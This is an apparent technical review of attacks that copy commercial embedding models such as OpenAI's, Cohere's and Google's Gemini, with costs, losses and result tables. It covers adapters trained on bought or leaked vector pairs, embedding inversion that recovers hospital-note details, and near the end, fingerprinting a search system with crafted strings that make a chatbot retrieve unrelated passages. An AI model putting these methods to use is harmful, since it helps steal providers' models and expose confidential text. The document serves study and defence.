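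The copy's internal vectors have only 384 numbers, so its outputs can span at most 384 of OpenAI's 1,536 dimensions. Even 384 random directions would capture, on average, a quarter of each vector's squared length, enough for a cosine of about 0.5. Training can produce much better directions because embeddings are not spread evenly over all dimensions. The small network may limit the copy's cosine, but probably not to as low as 0.54.

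Freezing most of the network is a more plausible cause. Kabumbus froze the first four layers to preserve what leaf-mt had learned, so only the last two layers and the output layer could adapt to OpenAI's vectors. Vujanic and Rückstieß trained every layer. They suggest that freezing also explains why an earlier project, which trained only an adapter between two frozen models, found a distance loss insufficient.

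The training texts probably also made the copy less accurate. The LEAF models were trained only on English, but about 97% of Kabumbus's texts were sentences from a multilingual collection. The layers Kabumbus froze included the first ones to process the words, so those layers could not learn the other languages. The documentation reports the cosine for DBpedia entries, which are in English and made up only about 3% of the training data.

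The learning rate, which started ten times higher than LEAF's, may also have contributed. A rate that high suits a new output layer but can damage layers that already work well. Text-embedding-3-small may also be harder to copy than the Arctic model, as the Waterloo team suspected of OpenAI's larger model. Training all the layers on English text at a lower learning rate would be an inexpensive test of the other explanations. If the cosine stayed near 0.5, the most likely explanation would be that text-embedding-3-small is harder to copy.

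### Retirement as a reason to copy

Customers have a reason to copy the model that encoded their documents, because its provider may retire it. In April 2026, OpenAI mistakenly included text-embedding-3-small in a list it sent customers of models that it would shut down that year. The forum thread *Deprecation notice* includes a correction that the model "is not being deprecated".

The mistake showed how much some customers depended on the model. In *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, one asked OpenAI to release the weights, because switching models would mean re-encoding their "entire history". A commenter in the other thread wanted a year's notice for embedding models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. In mid-November 2026, its list of planned retirements included no embedding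 models, and later that month endoflife.date, a site that tracks product lifetimes, still listed all three of OpenAI's as active.

Google has retired embedding models more recently. Choi announced in July 2025 that Google would retire embedding-001 that August and text-embedding-004 in January 2026. By February, customers were getting error messages instead of vectors, according to the forum thread *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*. Google Cloud has scheduled text-embedding-005 for retirement on April 1, 2027.

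Customers who still have their documents can encode them again, which costs $20 per billion tokens at text-embedding-3-small's price. They also already have text-vector pairs, so they could train a copy even after the shutdown. Customers who kept only the vectors would have to buy pairs for other texts before the shutdown. Six months is ample time, since OpenAI's rate limits for its lowest paid tier would let them collect 3.5 million pairs, as many as Kabumbus used, in about 20 hours.

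## Copies from a few thousand pairs: adapters on a public model

To copy OpenAI's and Cohere's models, researchers retrained networks that take text as input, using tens of thousands to millions of text-vector pairs. A cheaper method leaves a public embedding model unchanged and trains only an adapter, a small function g. For each text, the public model produces a vector u, and the adapter converts it into g(u), an estimate of the victim model's vector.

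Training an adapter takes fewer pairs because the public model already places related texts close together, so the adapter only has to learn how the victim model arranges them. The simplest adapter is a table of weights that makes each output number a weighted sum of the input numbers. If the public model's vectors have 1,024 numbers, each output number has 1,024 unknown weights, and each pair supplies one equation for them. About a thousand pairs would be enough if the two models were related by an exact linear rule, but real models are not, so copiers use more pairs and often a more flexible adapter.

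### Converting Qwen's vectors into Gemini's

Chivukula, Wang and Yoon (2026), in *ERA*, tested this method on gemini-embedding-001. All three work at Google, which owns the model, so the experiment was permitted. Their public model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which has about 600 million weights and returns 1,024 numbers per text, compared with Gemini's 3,072. In their tests, Gemini encoded the documents beforehand, and only the queries went through Qwen and the adapter.

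The adapter has two layers:

g(u) = C [swish(Au) × (Bu)], where swish(x) = x / (1 + e^−x)

A, B and C are trained weight matrices. The first layer computes two lists of 4,096 weighted sums, applies the swish function to one list, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The second layer turns the 4,096 products into 3,072 numbers. This standard form of the adapter has about 21 million weights.

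The loss for a batch of B texts has two parts:

L = (1/B) Σᵢ [1 − cos(g(uᵢ), tᵢ)] + (1/(B(B − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(g(uᵢ), g(uⱼ))²

Here tᵢ is Gemini's vector for text i. The first part is the cosine loss that the Waterloo team used. The second part grows when the adapter's outputs for different texts point in similar directions. It is included because the 4,000 training pairs contain only 12.3 million target numbers, fewer than the adapter has weights, so many different adapters would fit them. An adapter trained on so little data tends to return vectors close to the average of its targets, which makes documents hard to tell apart.

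A perfect copy would not minimize this loss. If Gemini's vectors for two texts have a cosine of 0.6, the correct outputs still add 0.36 to the second sum. The second sum helped in practice, though. With Google's older text-embedding-004 in place of Qwen, the full loss gave an nDCG@10 of 0.459 on ArguAna, compared with 0.340 for the distance loss from LEAF. On FiQA, the scores were 0.475 and 0.424. On three other test sets, the difference was at most 0.013.

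For the main experiment, Chivukula and colleagues drew 4,000 documents at random from each collection and trained an adapter in under ten minutes on one node of Google's TPU chips. They then continued training with queries, which needed no relevance labels. These runs used an earlier version of the loss with extra terms, which they report changed nDCG@10 by at most 0.02.

### Does the adapter improve on the public model?

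Qwen can also search without the adapter, so the adapter's scores mean little without Qwen's own for comparison. The paper reports Qwen's scores in a separate experiment that converted in the reverse direction, from Gemini to Qwen. The table combines both sets of results. All scores are nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Test set | Qwen encodes everything | Adapter trained on documents only | Adapter trained on documents and queries | Gemini encodes everything |
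|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.726 | 0.676 | 0.840 | 0.916 |
| FiQA | 0.469 | 0.289 | 0.458 | 0.620 |
| NFCorpus | 0.242 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.276 |
| ArguAna | 0.486 | 0.312 | 0.559 | 0.633 |
| SciDocs | 0.229 | 0.173 | 0.180 | 0.253 |
| **Average** | 0.430 | 0.332 | 0.453 | 0.540 |

An adapter trained only on documents did worse than Qwen alone on all five sets. After training with queries, it beat Qwen on SciFact and ArguAna but still did worse on the other three. On those three sets, a customer who still has the documents would therefore do better by encoding them again with Qwen.

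On SciFact and ArguAna, Gemini encoded the documents, so one of the two embeddings in each comparison came from the stronger model. The gains on these datasets therefore do not mean that the adapter improved Qwen's representation of the queries.

The search results also differed considerably from Gemini's. With the query-trained adapter, the top ten results included 70% of Gemini's top ten on ArguAna, 67% on SciFact, 53% on NFCorpus, 47% on SciDocs and 43% on FiQA. In one published search, the LEAF copy of Snowflake's model returned nine of the original's top ten.

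Chivukula and colleagues also trained a router, a small network meant to send hard queries to Gemini. With about a fifth of SciFact queries going to Gemini, the score rose from 0.840 to 0.860. Choosing the same number of queries at random should give about 0.856, because each query sent to Gemini gains 0.076 on average. The same calculation gives 0.475 for FiQA, slightly above the router's 0.473. The router therefore added little to average quality, although it caught three of the eight SciFact queries on which the adapter did worst. Sending fewer queries to Gemini cut the estimated average time per query from about 160 milliseconds to between 38 and 86.

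### Why queries help so much

SciFact has fewer than 900 training queries, yet adding them raised the score from 0.676 to 0.837. Chivukula and colleagues explain that embedding models place queries and documents in different regions of the space. An adapter trained only on documents has no examples from the query region, so its outputs there can be far off.

If the resulting errors have a part c that is the same for every query, a few queries are enough to correct it. Let q be Gemini's vector for a query and q + c + e the adapter's, where e is the error specific to that query. A document with vector d then gets the score

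(q + c + e) · d = q · d + c · d + e · d

The term c · d doesn't depend on the query, so it favours the same documents in every search. If it is 0.04 for one document and −0.02 for another, the first always gains 0.06 on the second. But c is a single vector, and every query pair gives an estimate of all 3,072 of its numbers. Averaging over a few hundred queries would remove most of the noise that e adds.

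ArguAna gives some support to this explanation. It has no training queries, so its adapter learned from the queries of SciFact, NFCorpus and FiQA, which cover science, nutrition and finance, yet its score rose from 0.312 to 0.559. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments that look like its documents, so the improvement can't come just from training on short texts. The models may encode the same text differently when it serves as a query. The SciDocs adapter also learned from the other sets' queries, but its score rose by only 0.007, so a shared error can't be the whole explanation.

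On FiQA, some of the improvement probably came from a change in the training method. The score was 0.289 with documents only, 0.354 after adding FiQA's own queries and 0.458 with queries from all three sets, but the last step also removed one term of the loss and an extra training stage. These changes did not apply when text-embedding-004 was the source model, and the three scores were then 0.378, 0.464 and 0.459. In that case, adding FiQA's own queries raised the score, and adding the other sets' queries made little difference.

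### Choosing which documents to buy

With only a few hundred pairs, the choice of documents can matter as much as their number. Chivukula and colleagues give the example of a collection with 900 near-duplicates on one topic and 100 documents on other topics. A random sample of 100 would contain about 90 near-duplicates, and most of the pairs made from them would teach the adapter the same thing.

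Their alternative is farthest-point sampling. It starts with one document, then repeatedly adds the candidate that is least similar to its closest match among the documents already chosen. If three candidates have cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 with their closest matches, the method adds the third.

The next table compares the two methods at three sample sizes, using adapters trained only on documents. The scores measure agreement with Gemini, computed like nDCG@10 but with Gemini's own top ten as the correct answers. Each cell gives the score for the random sample, then the spread-out sample. The collection sizes come from *Embedding-Converter* (Yoon and Arık, 2025).

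| Test set | Documents in collection | 100 pairs | 400 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 0.142 / 0.241 | 0.361 / 0.568 | 0.563 / 0.670 |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 0.175 / 0.190 | 0.401 / 0.434 | 0.509 / 0.544 |
| NFCorpus | 3,633 | 0.188 / 0.152 | 0.379 / 0.401 | 0.478 / 0.496 |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 0.041 / 0.036 | 0.183 / 0.173 | 0.302 / 0.317 |
| SciDocs | 25,657 | 0.090 / 0.063 | 0.298 / 0.250 | 0.424 / 0.391 |

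On ArguAna, 1,000 documents chosen by farthest-point sampling gave about the same agreement as 4,000 random ones (0.670 and 0.666). The gains on SciFact and NFCorpus were small. On SciDocs, random sampling was better at every size, because outliers made up much of the farthest-point sample. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be chance.

The method needs the victim's vectors for the whole collection before it can choose documents. A customer with an existing index already has them, but an attacker would have to buy 57,638 FiQA vectors to select 400 documents. The attacker could instead choose documents using vectors from the public model, which are free. This should work if roughly the same documents are unusual in both models, but Chivukula and colleagues did not test it.

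The main experiment gave the adapter an advantage by training it on documents from the collections it would later search. The 4,000 training documents made up 77% of SciFact but only 7% of FiQA, and NFCorpus has fewer than 4,000 documents in total. Adapters trained on general text might do worse on a specialized collection. *Generalizable and Composable Multi-Model Embedding Translation*, which tested conversions between ten models, warns that these conversions become unreliable on text unlike the training data.

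### The price of 4,000 vectors

Gemini's vectors cost $0.15 per million tokens, according to Choi. The cost of 4,000 vectors depends on the length of the texts:

| Length of each text | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 74 tokens, the average in the Waterloo attack | 0.3 million | $0.04 |
| 300 tokens, roughly a research abstract | 1.2 million | $0.18 |
| 2,048 tokens, the model's limit | 8.2 million | $1.23 |

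Google also has a free tier, so the vectors may cost nothing. SciFact, NFCorpus and FiQA have fewer than 10,000 training queries in total, and also embedding them would cost about three cents if each is 20 tokens long.

A customer with a Gemini index and the original documents already has the document pairs, and only needs to run those texts through Qwen and buy Gemini vectors for some queries. Raising the price per token would not deter this kind of copying. Neither would limiting volume, since an ordinary small customer could easily make 4,000 requests.

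### Converting whole collections

Yoon and Arık, also at Google, had earlier trained adapters on far more data, roughly four million pairs. They used up to 500,000 passages from each of 14 BEIR collections, or half of each smaller collection, along with about 500,000 MS MARCO queries. Their adapter for converting between two versions of Google's Gecko model has four layers and about 35 million weights.

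Their loss adds two terms to the ordinary error in each vector. Both compare distances between texts before and after conversion, one for random pairs and the other for each text and its 100 nearest neighbours.

They mostly converted documents and let the target model encode the queries. That suits a company that wants to try a new model without re-encoding its collection. They also tested the reverse, converting the queries and using the target model's document vectors. The table shows average nDCG@10 on 13 BEIR sets, whose collections supplied much of the training text, and on 12 sets of forum questions that were not in the training data.

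| Conversion | Test sets | Source model alone | Documents converted | Queries converted | Target model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Gecko to newer Gecko | BEIR | 0.507 | 0.536 | 0.526 | 0.561 |
| Older Gecko to newer Gecko | forums | 0.427 | 0.454 | 0.435 | 0.481 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to newer Gecko | BEIR | 0.521 | 0.531 | 0.517 | 0.561 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to newer Gecko | forums | 0.425 | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.481 |

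Converting queries always worked worse than converting documents, probably because all the training queries came from MS MARCO. Between the two Gecko models, converted queries closed 36% of the gap between source and target on BEIR but only 14% on the forums. With OpenAI's model as the source, converted queries scored slightly below the source alone on BEIR.

The results were better when Yoon and Arık converted document embeddings from GTE-Large, a public BERT-based model, into Gemini's space. Averaged over four sets, GTE-Large scored 0.476 alone, the converted embeddings 0.547 and Gemini 0.569. However, they used SciFact, the set with the largest gain, to decide when to stop training. On SciDocs, the converted embeddings scored slightly below GTE-Large alone.

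In another of their experiments, training only on MS MARCO, as the Waterloo team did, lowered the average search score from 0.537 to 0.519. This agrees with the Waterloo team's expectation that more varied texts would help, but it is unclear how far the benefit extends to new collections. Although the paper describes the test sets as the forums, the scores resemble those it reports for BEIR. For BEIR, the varied training data included the test collections' own documents.

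### Simpler adapters and ready-made ones

*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) compared three small adapters, each trained on 20,000 pairs, for companies that upgrade their embedding model but keep the old index. The simplest is a rotation, which a standard matrix calculation finds in 10 to 15 seconds on a CPU. The second is a linear function with a restricted number of weights. The third adds a nonlinear correction from a small network and takes about a minute to train on an A100.

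Vejendla tested only public models. When queries from a newer model, MPNet, were converted to search documents encoded by an older one, MiniLM, the rotation found 95% to 97% of the expected documents and the nonlinear adapter found 98% to 99%. Trained on only 5,000 pairs, the nonlinear adapter still found over 97% on a news collection. The remaining errors mostly involved rare names and articles on the border between two topics.

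These percentages are surprisingly high. The expected documents were the ten nearest according to MPNet, but the adapter was trained to reproduce MiniLM's vector for each text. A perfect adapter would therefore return MiniLM's ten nearest documents, so a score of 99% implies that the two models agree on almost every result. Models seldom agree that closely. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which the top-ten lists of different models had little overlap. The searches also found 59% to 72% of the expected documents without an adapter, which is hard to explain because the two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions. The results from Google are a safer guide to what an adapter can do.

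Vejendla also tested an artificial collection of encyclopedia entries in which the relation between old and new vectors was simple for half the categories and more complicated for the other half. A single adapter found 85% of the expected documents, and two specialized adapters found 94%. A copier with a mixed collection might therefore train one adapter per subject, though each would need its own pairs.

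Some adapters are free to download, including the 49 in Queryn's *Embedding Translation* collection, which convert vectors from eight source models to seven target models. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is one of the targets, so someone can imitate it by combining a public model with a downloaded adapter, without buying any vectors. Queryn trained the adapters on about 350,000 texts from research abstracts, court cases, encyclopedia passages and financial news, and has also published the paired vectors. It cautions that converted vectors are only approximations and that accuracy drops for some pairs of models.

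### Learning from leaked pairs

An attacker may also get pairs from a data breach. In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who has a small set of documents with their vectors, and other vectors whose texts are secret, but cannot query the model that produced the vectors. They asked whether a stand-in for that model would help recover the secret texts, since some companies treat stored vectors as safe to share.

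The stand-in added a linear adapter to GTR-base, a public embedding model whose weights stayed fixed. Training reduced the squared error in each vector and the error in the cosine similarities between texts. A further step made the stand-in's vectors hard to distinguish from the victim's. The victims were OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and two public models. The researchers usually used 8,000 leaked pairs, but tried from 500 to 16,000.

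The number of pairs had a large effect on the stand-in's quality. Huang and colleagues measured this quality by dividing the attack's success with the stand-in by its success with the real encoder. The ratio was about 50% with 2,000 pairs and over 70% with 8,000. With 16,000, the stand-in worked about as well as the real encoder.

Switching between public models changed the similarity of the recovered text to the original by less than two percentage points, and using the victim's own architecture gave little or no advantage. The attacker therefore did not need to know which model had produced the vectors. With 8,000 pairs, training the adapter raised the similarity from about 0.41 with an untrained stand-in to 0.49 with the full method.

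On ordinary text, the attack usually recovered some of the subject but little of the exact wording, and it did worse on longer sentences. It did far better on the opening sentences of hospital notes, where it recovered most of the personal and medical details with 4,000 leaked pairs. Those sentences are easier to reconstruct than most documents because they are short and follow a fixed pattern. The ratios can't be compared with search scores, but they show that a small leak can expose other texts in the same database.

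Raelijohn and colleagues compare this attack with several others and list it as the only one that needs no access to the victim's encoder. Two of the newer attacks they describe also use a linear conversion between the attacker's model and the victim's. Organizations that store confidential text as vectors should protect the vectors as carefully as the text.

### Conversion without any pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, learns to convert one model's vectors into another's without access to the text behind any of them. It takes a million vectors from each model, computed from different texts, and relies on the idea that different models arrange the same meanings in similar patterns.

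Two conversion networks, one in each direction, are trained against other networks that are trained to distinguish converted vectors from real ones. Converting a vector to the other space and back must also return roughly the original, and the dot products between the texts' vectors must stay about the same. When the researchers removed either of these requirements, the method failed.

In tests on public models, vectors converted by vec2vec had average cosines of 0.74 to 0.92 with the correct ones. These averages are hard to interpret on their own, because a simpler method got 0.85 for one pair of models while matching almost no texts correctly. For the same pair, vec2vec's average was only 0.87, but the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates 93% of the time. Across the 20 conversions in the main test, this rate ranged from 82% to 100%.

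The method needs many more vectors than an adapter trained on pairs. In one test, Jha and colleagues kept a million vectors from the target model but reduced the number from the source model. The method found the right match 81% of the time with 50,000 source vectors, but only 1% of the time with 10,000. Accuracy also fell sharply on medical records for most pairs of models. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

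An API customer has little use for vec2vec, because a few thousand pairs cost less than a dollar and are much easier to learn from. Vec2vec could help someone who has only vectors, for example from an old database whose texts are lost and whose encoder no longer exists. Jha and colleagues tested retrieval on captioned images rather than text documents, so it's unclear whether the converted vectors would be accurate enough for document search.

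### What an adapter cannot restore

An adapter takes only the public model's vector as input, not the text. If the public model gives two texts the same vector, the adapter must return the same output for both, however different the victim's vectors are. For example, a public model that simply averaged the vectors of individual words would give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector.

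The limit can be stated exactly. Let t be the victim's vector and u the public model's. For every adapter g,

E‖g(u) − t‖² ≥ E‖t − E[t | u]‖²

where E is an average over texts and E[t | u] is the average of the victim's vectors for all texts that share the vector u. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the adapter, so neither more pairs nor a larger adapter can reduce it. If two texts share a public vector and the victim's vectors for them have a cosine of 0.8, the best compromise lies halfway between them and has a cosine of √0.9, or about 0.95, with each.

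Two texts that are far apart in the victim's space may be very close together in the public model's, though they rarely have exactly the same vector. The adapter then has to magnify the small difference between them, which also magnifies any noise and takes many pairs to learn.

Chivukula and colleagues name this limit as a weakness of their method, but it does not account for all the losses in their tests. On SciDocs, Qwen alone scored 0.229 and the adapter 0.180, although Gemini's document vectors should have given the adapter an advantage. The adapter therefore failed to carry over useful information from Qwen's query vectors. Adapters from Gemini to Qwen also lost information. They found only 49% to 73% of Qwen's top ten documents, even though Gemini is the stronger model and its vectors are three times as long. Better training might recover some of these losses, but a copier would have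 to retrain the public model itself to recover distinctions that the model has discarded, so that its layers can learn from the words again.

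## What the choice of starting model contributes

An attacker who retrains a whole network to copy an embedding model has to choose a network to start from. A bare language model such as BERT has learned to predict missing words but not to produce useful embeddings, which a public embedding model can already do. An attacker who can guess which pretrained network the victim's developers built on can also gain an advantage by starting from the same one. Tamber and colleagues suspect that their BERT copies had this advantage with Cohere's model but not with OpenAI's.

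### What a bare language model has to learn

A language model without embedding training performs poorly at search because its vectors for unrelated texts point in almost the same direction. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model that had this problem. Before embedding training, its vectors for different texts had an average cosine of 0.98, and its nDCG@10 on ten search tests was 0.236. After permitted distillation from Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the average cosine fell to 0.09 and nDCG@10 rose to 0.593. The loss also included a small penalty for similar vectors, so the teacher may not account for all of the improvement. An output layer expanded the student's vectors from 768 numbers to the teacher's 3,072, as in the BERT base copy of OpenAI's model, so a difference in length doesn't prevent a large gain, though it may reduce it.

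A bare model can also improve a great deal without a teacher. *TALAS* (2026), a study of permitted distillation, started from a bare MiniLM with 22 million weights that averaged 52.6 on nine classification and similarity tests, compared with 79.3 for its teacher. SimCSE trains a model without a teacher by encoding each sentence twice with different parts of the network switched off, then pulling the two vectors together and pushing other sentences away. It raised the student's average to 68.8, closing 61% of the gap to the teacher, while the distillation method DSKD reached 69.8, closing 64%. None of these tests involved search, but they suggest that an attacker who starts from a bare model uses part of the purchased data to teach it a general skill that free models already have.

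A model trained from a bare network can still perform well with enough data. In *Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages*, Dadas, Poświata and colleagues (2026) trained six Polish search models from bare networks. Their permitted teacher, BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2, scored 63.3 on 41 Polish search tests. The largest student, with 1 billion weights, scored 64.1, and one with 400 million scored 63.2.

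Part of that success came from a final training stage that used a separate model's relevance judgments. This stage added 1.4 to 3.1 points to each student's score, so distillation alone left the largest student about 0.6 to 2.3 points behind its teacher. The students also had to learn only Polish, while the teacher handles many languages. For the two largest students, the teacher encoded about 53 million texts. If those texts averaged 74 tokens, as in the Waterloo attack, OpenAI would charge about $510 to embed them.

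### What a public embedding model saves

In 2024, Tamber and colleagues made slightly better copies when they started from Contriever than when they started from BERT base. But their 2025 copies, which started from BERT base, scored just as well on BEIR as the earlier Contriever copies (45.9 against 45.3 for copies of Cohere's model, and 43.5 against 43.3 for copies of OpenAI's).

The researchers had changed other settings in the meantime. They cut the batch size from 575 texts to 256, so each pass through the 8.7 million pairs made about 34,000 updates to the weights instead of 15,000. LEAF's developers had also matched their teacher more closely with smaller batches. The extra updates may have made up for a slightly worse start. An attacker with millions of pairs can evidently do without Contriever, but the comparison doesn't measure how much Contriever helps when the other settings are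 the same.

Starting from a public embedding model probably saves queries more than it improves the final copy. When there are few training pairs, the copy's behaviour on new texts depends heavily on what the network had already learned, but training on millions of pairs can replace most of that. The adapters for Google's Gemini model are consistent with this, since they relied on a public model and were trained on about 4,000 document pairs and some queries. However, nobody has compared copies of a commercial model trained on the same small samples with and without a public embedding model as the starting point.

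Starting from a public model would save little in API fees, because 100,000 OpenAI vectors cost about $1. It would be more valuable to an attacker who has a fixed number of leaked pairs or wants to cut GPU time. But it doesn't guarantee success. The amateur copy of text-embedding-3-small started from a good public embedding model and reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

Contriever is also an old public embedding model. Snowflake's Arctic model, which searches about as well as the commercial originals, would be a more obvious choice today. Because Arctic is already so good, training it to match OpenAI's vectors might make it worse at search while making it compatible with documents stored as OpenAI embeddings.

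### Distilling into models that can already search

In *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers*, Dubovikov, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) measured how much public embedding models can still gain from a stronger teacher. The students were Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and E5-large-v2, and the permitted teacher was Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They took 8,899 queries from SciFact, NFCorpus and FiQA, chose 32 documents for each by keyword matching, and trained each student to reproduce the differences between the teacher's cosines for the 32 documents. The table shows average nDCG@10 before and after training.

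| Student | Three training collections (teacher: 0.602) | Gap closed | Five other collections (teacher: 0.631) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.506 → 0.524 | 19% | 0.575 → 0.587 | 21% |
| E5-large-v2 | 0.500 → 0.518 | 18% | 0.480 → 0.544 | 42% |

On the training collections, the E5 and Qwen students each closed less than a fifth of the gap. The bare MiniLM closed 64% of its gap, partly because it began so far behind, and most of its gain came from learning what E5 and Qwen had already learned. Its higher percentage therefore doesn't show that a bare model is a better start than a public embedding model. On the five other collections, Qwen began 0.095 ahead of E5 and finished 0.043 ahead, so training reduced the effect of the starting model but did not remove it.

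The experiment also gave the students far less information than a vector-copying attack would, because it matched scores and each query-document pair supplies only one. The training set contained 284,768 scores, while 100,000 vectors from Cohere contain 102 million numbers. Dubovikov and colleagues made only one pass through the data and trained small additions to the network instead of all its weights. Matching scores also does not fix the orientation of the vectors, so query-only use would be unreliable. They did not compare score matching with vector matching.

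They did find that better training data and a better loss could raise the gains to 0.030 for Qwen and 0.037 for E5, about a third of the gap. The better data came from letting the teacher choose 31 wrong but similar documents for each query. The teacher gives such documents nearly equal scores, which causes trouble for the original loss:

L = (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

Here k is the number of documents, rᵢ is the student's score for document i minus the teacher's, and r̄ is the average of these differences. Suppose the teacher gives three documents 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69, and the student gives them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The student's order is already right, but the loss is 0.024, and training reduces it by moving the student's scores closer together. The better loss uses the correlation between the two lists of scores. That correlation is already perfect here, so this loss doesn't push the student to change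 the spread of its scores.

On these harder documents, training on a label marking the relevant document worked at least as well as training on the teacher's scores. The teacher was useful mainly for selecting the documents, so a developer with relevance labels would need it for little else.

### Was Cohere's model easier to copy because of BERT?

Tamber and colleagues guessed that Cohere started from BERT large, partly because of its model's public tokenizer and vector length. The model's 512-token limit also matches BERT's, while the much longer limit and vectors of OpenAI's model suggest a different origin. They think this could explain why a BERT copy trained on 100,000 Cohere pairs outscored one trained on 400,000 OpenAI pairs, by 50.0 to 47.3 on the seven tests of the 2024 version.

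More than half of that lead came from the small TREC-COVID test. Without it, the Cohere copy still did better with a quarter of the data, averaging 47.1 against 45.6.

The clues about Cohere's model fit BERT large, but they don't prove that Cohere started from Google's weights. Cohere could have pretrained its own network with BERT's tokenizer and dimensions. In that case, a copy that started from BERT would share the design of Cohere's model but not its pretrained weights.

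Results from Jha and colleagues show that starting from the same weights can make embedding models produce similar vectors. Before testing their conversion method, they compared the unconverted vectors of several public models. For the same text, vectors from the BERT-based models GTE, E5 and Stella had average cosines between 0.38 and 0.68 with one another. In at least 99% of cases, the closest of 8,192 vectors from another of these models belonged to the same text. The cosines were close to zero between these models and Granite, which is based on RoBERTa, a model with nearly the same design as BERT but separately trained weights.

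The three BERT-based models probably inherited their similar orientation from BERT, although overlapping training data may have contributed. If Cohere's model also came from BERT large, a copy that started from BERT large would already share part of the victim's arrangement of embeddings. The new output layer in the Waterloo copies would scramble the orientation at first, but a linear layer can learn to correct that from relatively few pairs.

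An attacker could check the inference by comparing Cohere's free vectors with vectors from public embedding models that started from BERT large. If the public vector closest to each Cohere vector usually came from the same text, a common origin would be very likely. A negative result would be inconclusive, because Cohere could have added an output layer that rotates every vector. Tamber and colleagues report no such check.

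Some of their results are evidence that the backbone is not the full explanation. The next table shows BEIR averages from the 2025 version when the copy encodes either the queries or the documents and the original model encodes the other.

| The copy's role | Cohere (original: 52.8) | OpenAI (original: 52.5) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base encodes queries | 51.5 | 45.6 |
| BERT base encodes documents | 46.2 | 47.4 |
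| BERT large encodes queries | 51.9 | 47.4 |
| BERT large encodes documents | 47.3 | 49.7 |

Cohere's model was easier to copy for queries, but OpenAI's was easier to copy for documents. A shared backbone should help with both. Switching to BERT large also helped the OpenAI copy more than the Cohere copy in every setting, although Cohere's model presumably started from BERT large. For queries, the Cohere copy may have gained less because it had little room to improve. That can't explain the result for documents, where the Cohere copy was still more than five points below the original.

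A constant error c, like the one the Gemini adapters seem to make, could explain why the OpenAI copy does worse on queries than on documents. Adding c to a query vector favours some documents over others. Adding it to every document vector changes all the scores in a search by the same amount, q · c, so the ranking stays the same. This would account for the OpenAI copy's results whatever backbone OpenAI used, but Cohere's pattern is the opposite and needs another explanation.

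Cohere's model may also have been easier to copy for queries because its vectors have fewer dimensions that a BERT base copy can't reproduce. It could also be a smaller model, though neither company discloses its model's size. Of the two LEAF copies, the one with the larger teacher fell further behind in search, so size may matter.

Some teachers may be harder to imitate for reasons unrelated to the student's origin. Dadas and colleagues trained the same small student, mmBERT-base, to imitate four teachers, and it trailed them by 5.0 to 9.8 points. All four teachers have billions of weights, so none of them came from the student's network. The BERT base copies trailed Cohere's original by 6.9 points and OpenAI's by 9.0. Those two gaps differ by 2.1 points, less than the 4.8-point range across the four teachers.

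A teacher's own score does not predict how well its student will do. Pplx-Embed-v1-4B, the teacher that gave the best results, averaged 63.7 on the researchers' 150 search tests, slightly below the 64.2 averaged by INF-Retriever-v1, which they rejected.

The score-distillation experiment gives another reason for doubt, because the Qwen student gained no more on the training collections than E5 did, even though it belongs to the same family as its teacher. But models in one family usually have different weights, so this tests the effect of a shared family, not of a shared starting point. No published experiment separates the backbone's effect from the other explanations.

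### Hiding the backbone

Tamber and colleagues recommend that providers start from a network that attackers cannot guess or obtain, and that they avoid revealing details such as the tokenizer. OpenAI had not disclosed its backbone, but when the BERT large copies encoded both queries and documents, the copy of its model did almost as well on BEIR as the copy of Cohere's, so secrecy did little to prevent that use. Secrecy may have helped OpenAI more when the copy encoded only queries, where it scored lower, but the other explanations could also account for that score.

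Hiding a public backbone is also less effective than using a private one. An attacker could buy 100,000 vectors once and train a small copy from each likely candidate. At the Waterloo training cost of $4.40 per copy, trying ten networks the size of BERT base would cost about $45, including OpenAI's fee but not the development set. Larger candidates would cost more to train. The copy with the lowest loss on new texts would be a good starting point, even if it didn't identify the victim's backbone with certainty. If the provider had never released the backbone's weights, the attacker could not start from it.

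Pretraining a private backbone is expensive for a small company, but OpenAI and Cohere already develop their own language models. Withholding the tokenizer costs less, though it inconveniences honest customers, who use it to count tokens and check whether a text will fit. Without it, Cohere's customers would still see the 512-token limit and the vector length.

### Recognizing a known model

Two 2026 studies show attackers can often identify the embedding model inside a search system without seeing any vectors. Raelijohn and colleagues sent the same queries to a search system and to 13 public models, then eliminated each model that returned different documents. When the system returned three documents, they could identify the right model with a single query using any of 1,249 of the 7,433 questions they generated, or any of the 11 strings of random letters they tried. Their method assumes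 the right model is among the candidates, and they did not test closed commercial models.

*The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) considered an attacker who knew 19 models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, but could face any of 53. If the system showed its search results, the attacker could send 20 ordinary queries, collect the passages that came back and search them with each known model. A model that returned the same results as the system did was the likely match.

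If the system showed only a chatbot's answer, the attacker added a 30-token string to an ordinary question. An optimization program had chosen the string to make one known model, and preferably no other, retrieve passages about an unrelated subject. A question about George Washington might then produce an answer about Harry Potter only if the system used that model.

| What the attacker sees | Correct results |
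|---|---|
| Full ranking of documents | 53 of 53 |
| Top three documents in no order | 50 of 53 |
| Chatbot's answer only | 49 of 53 |
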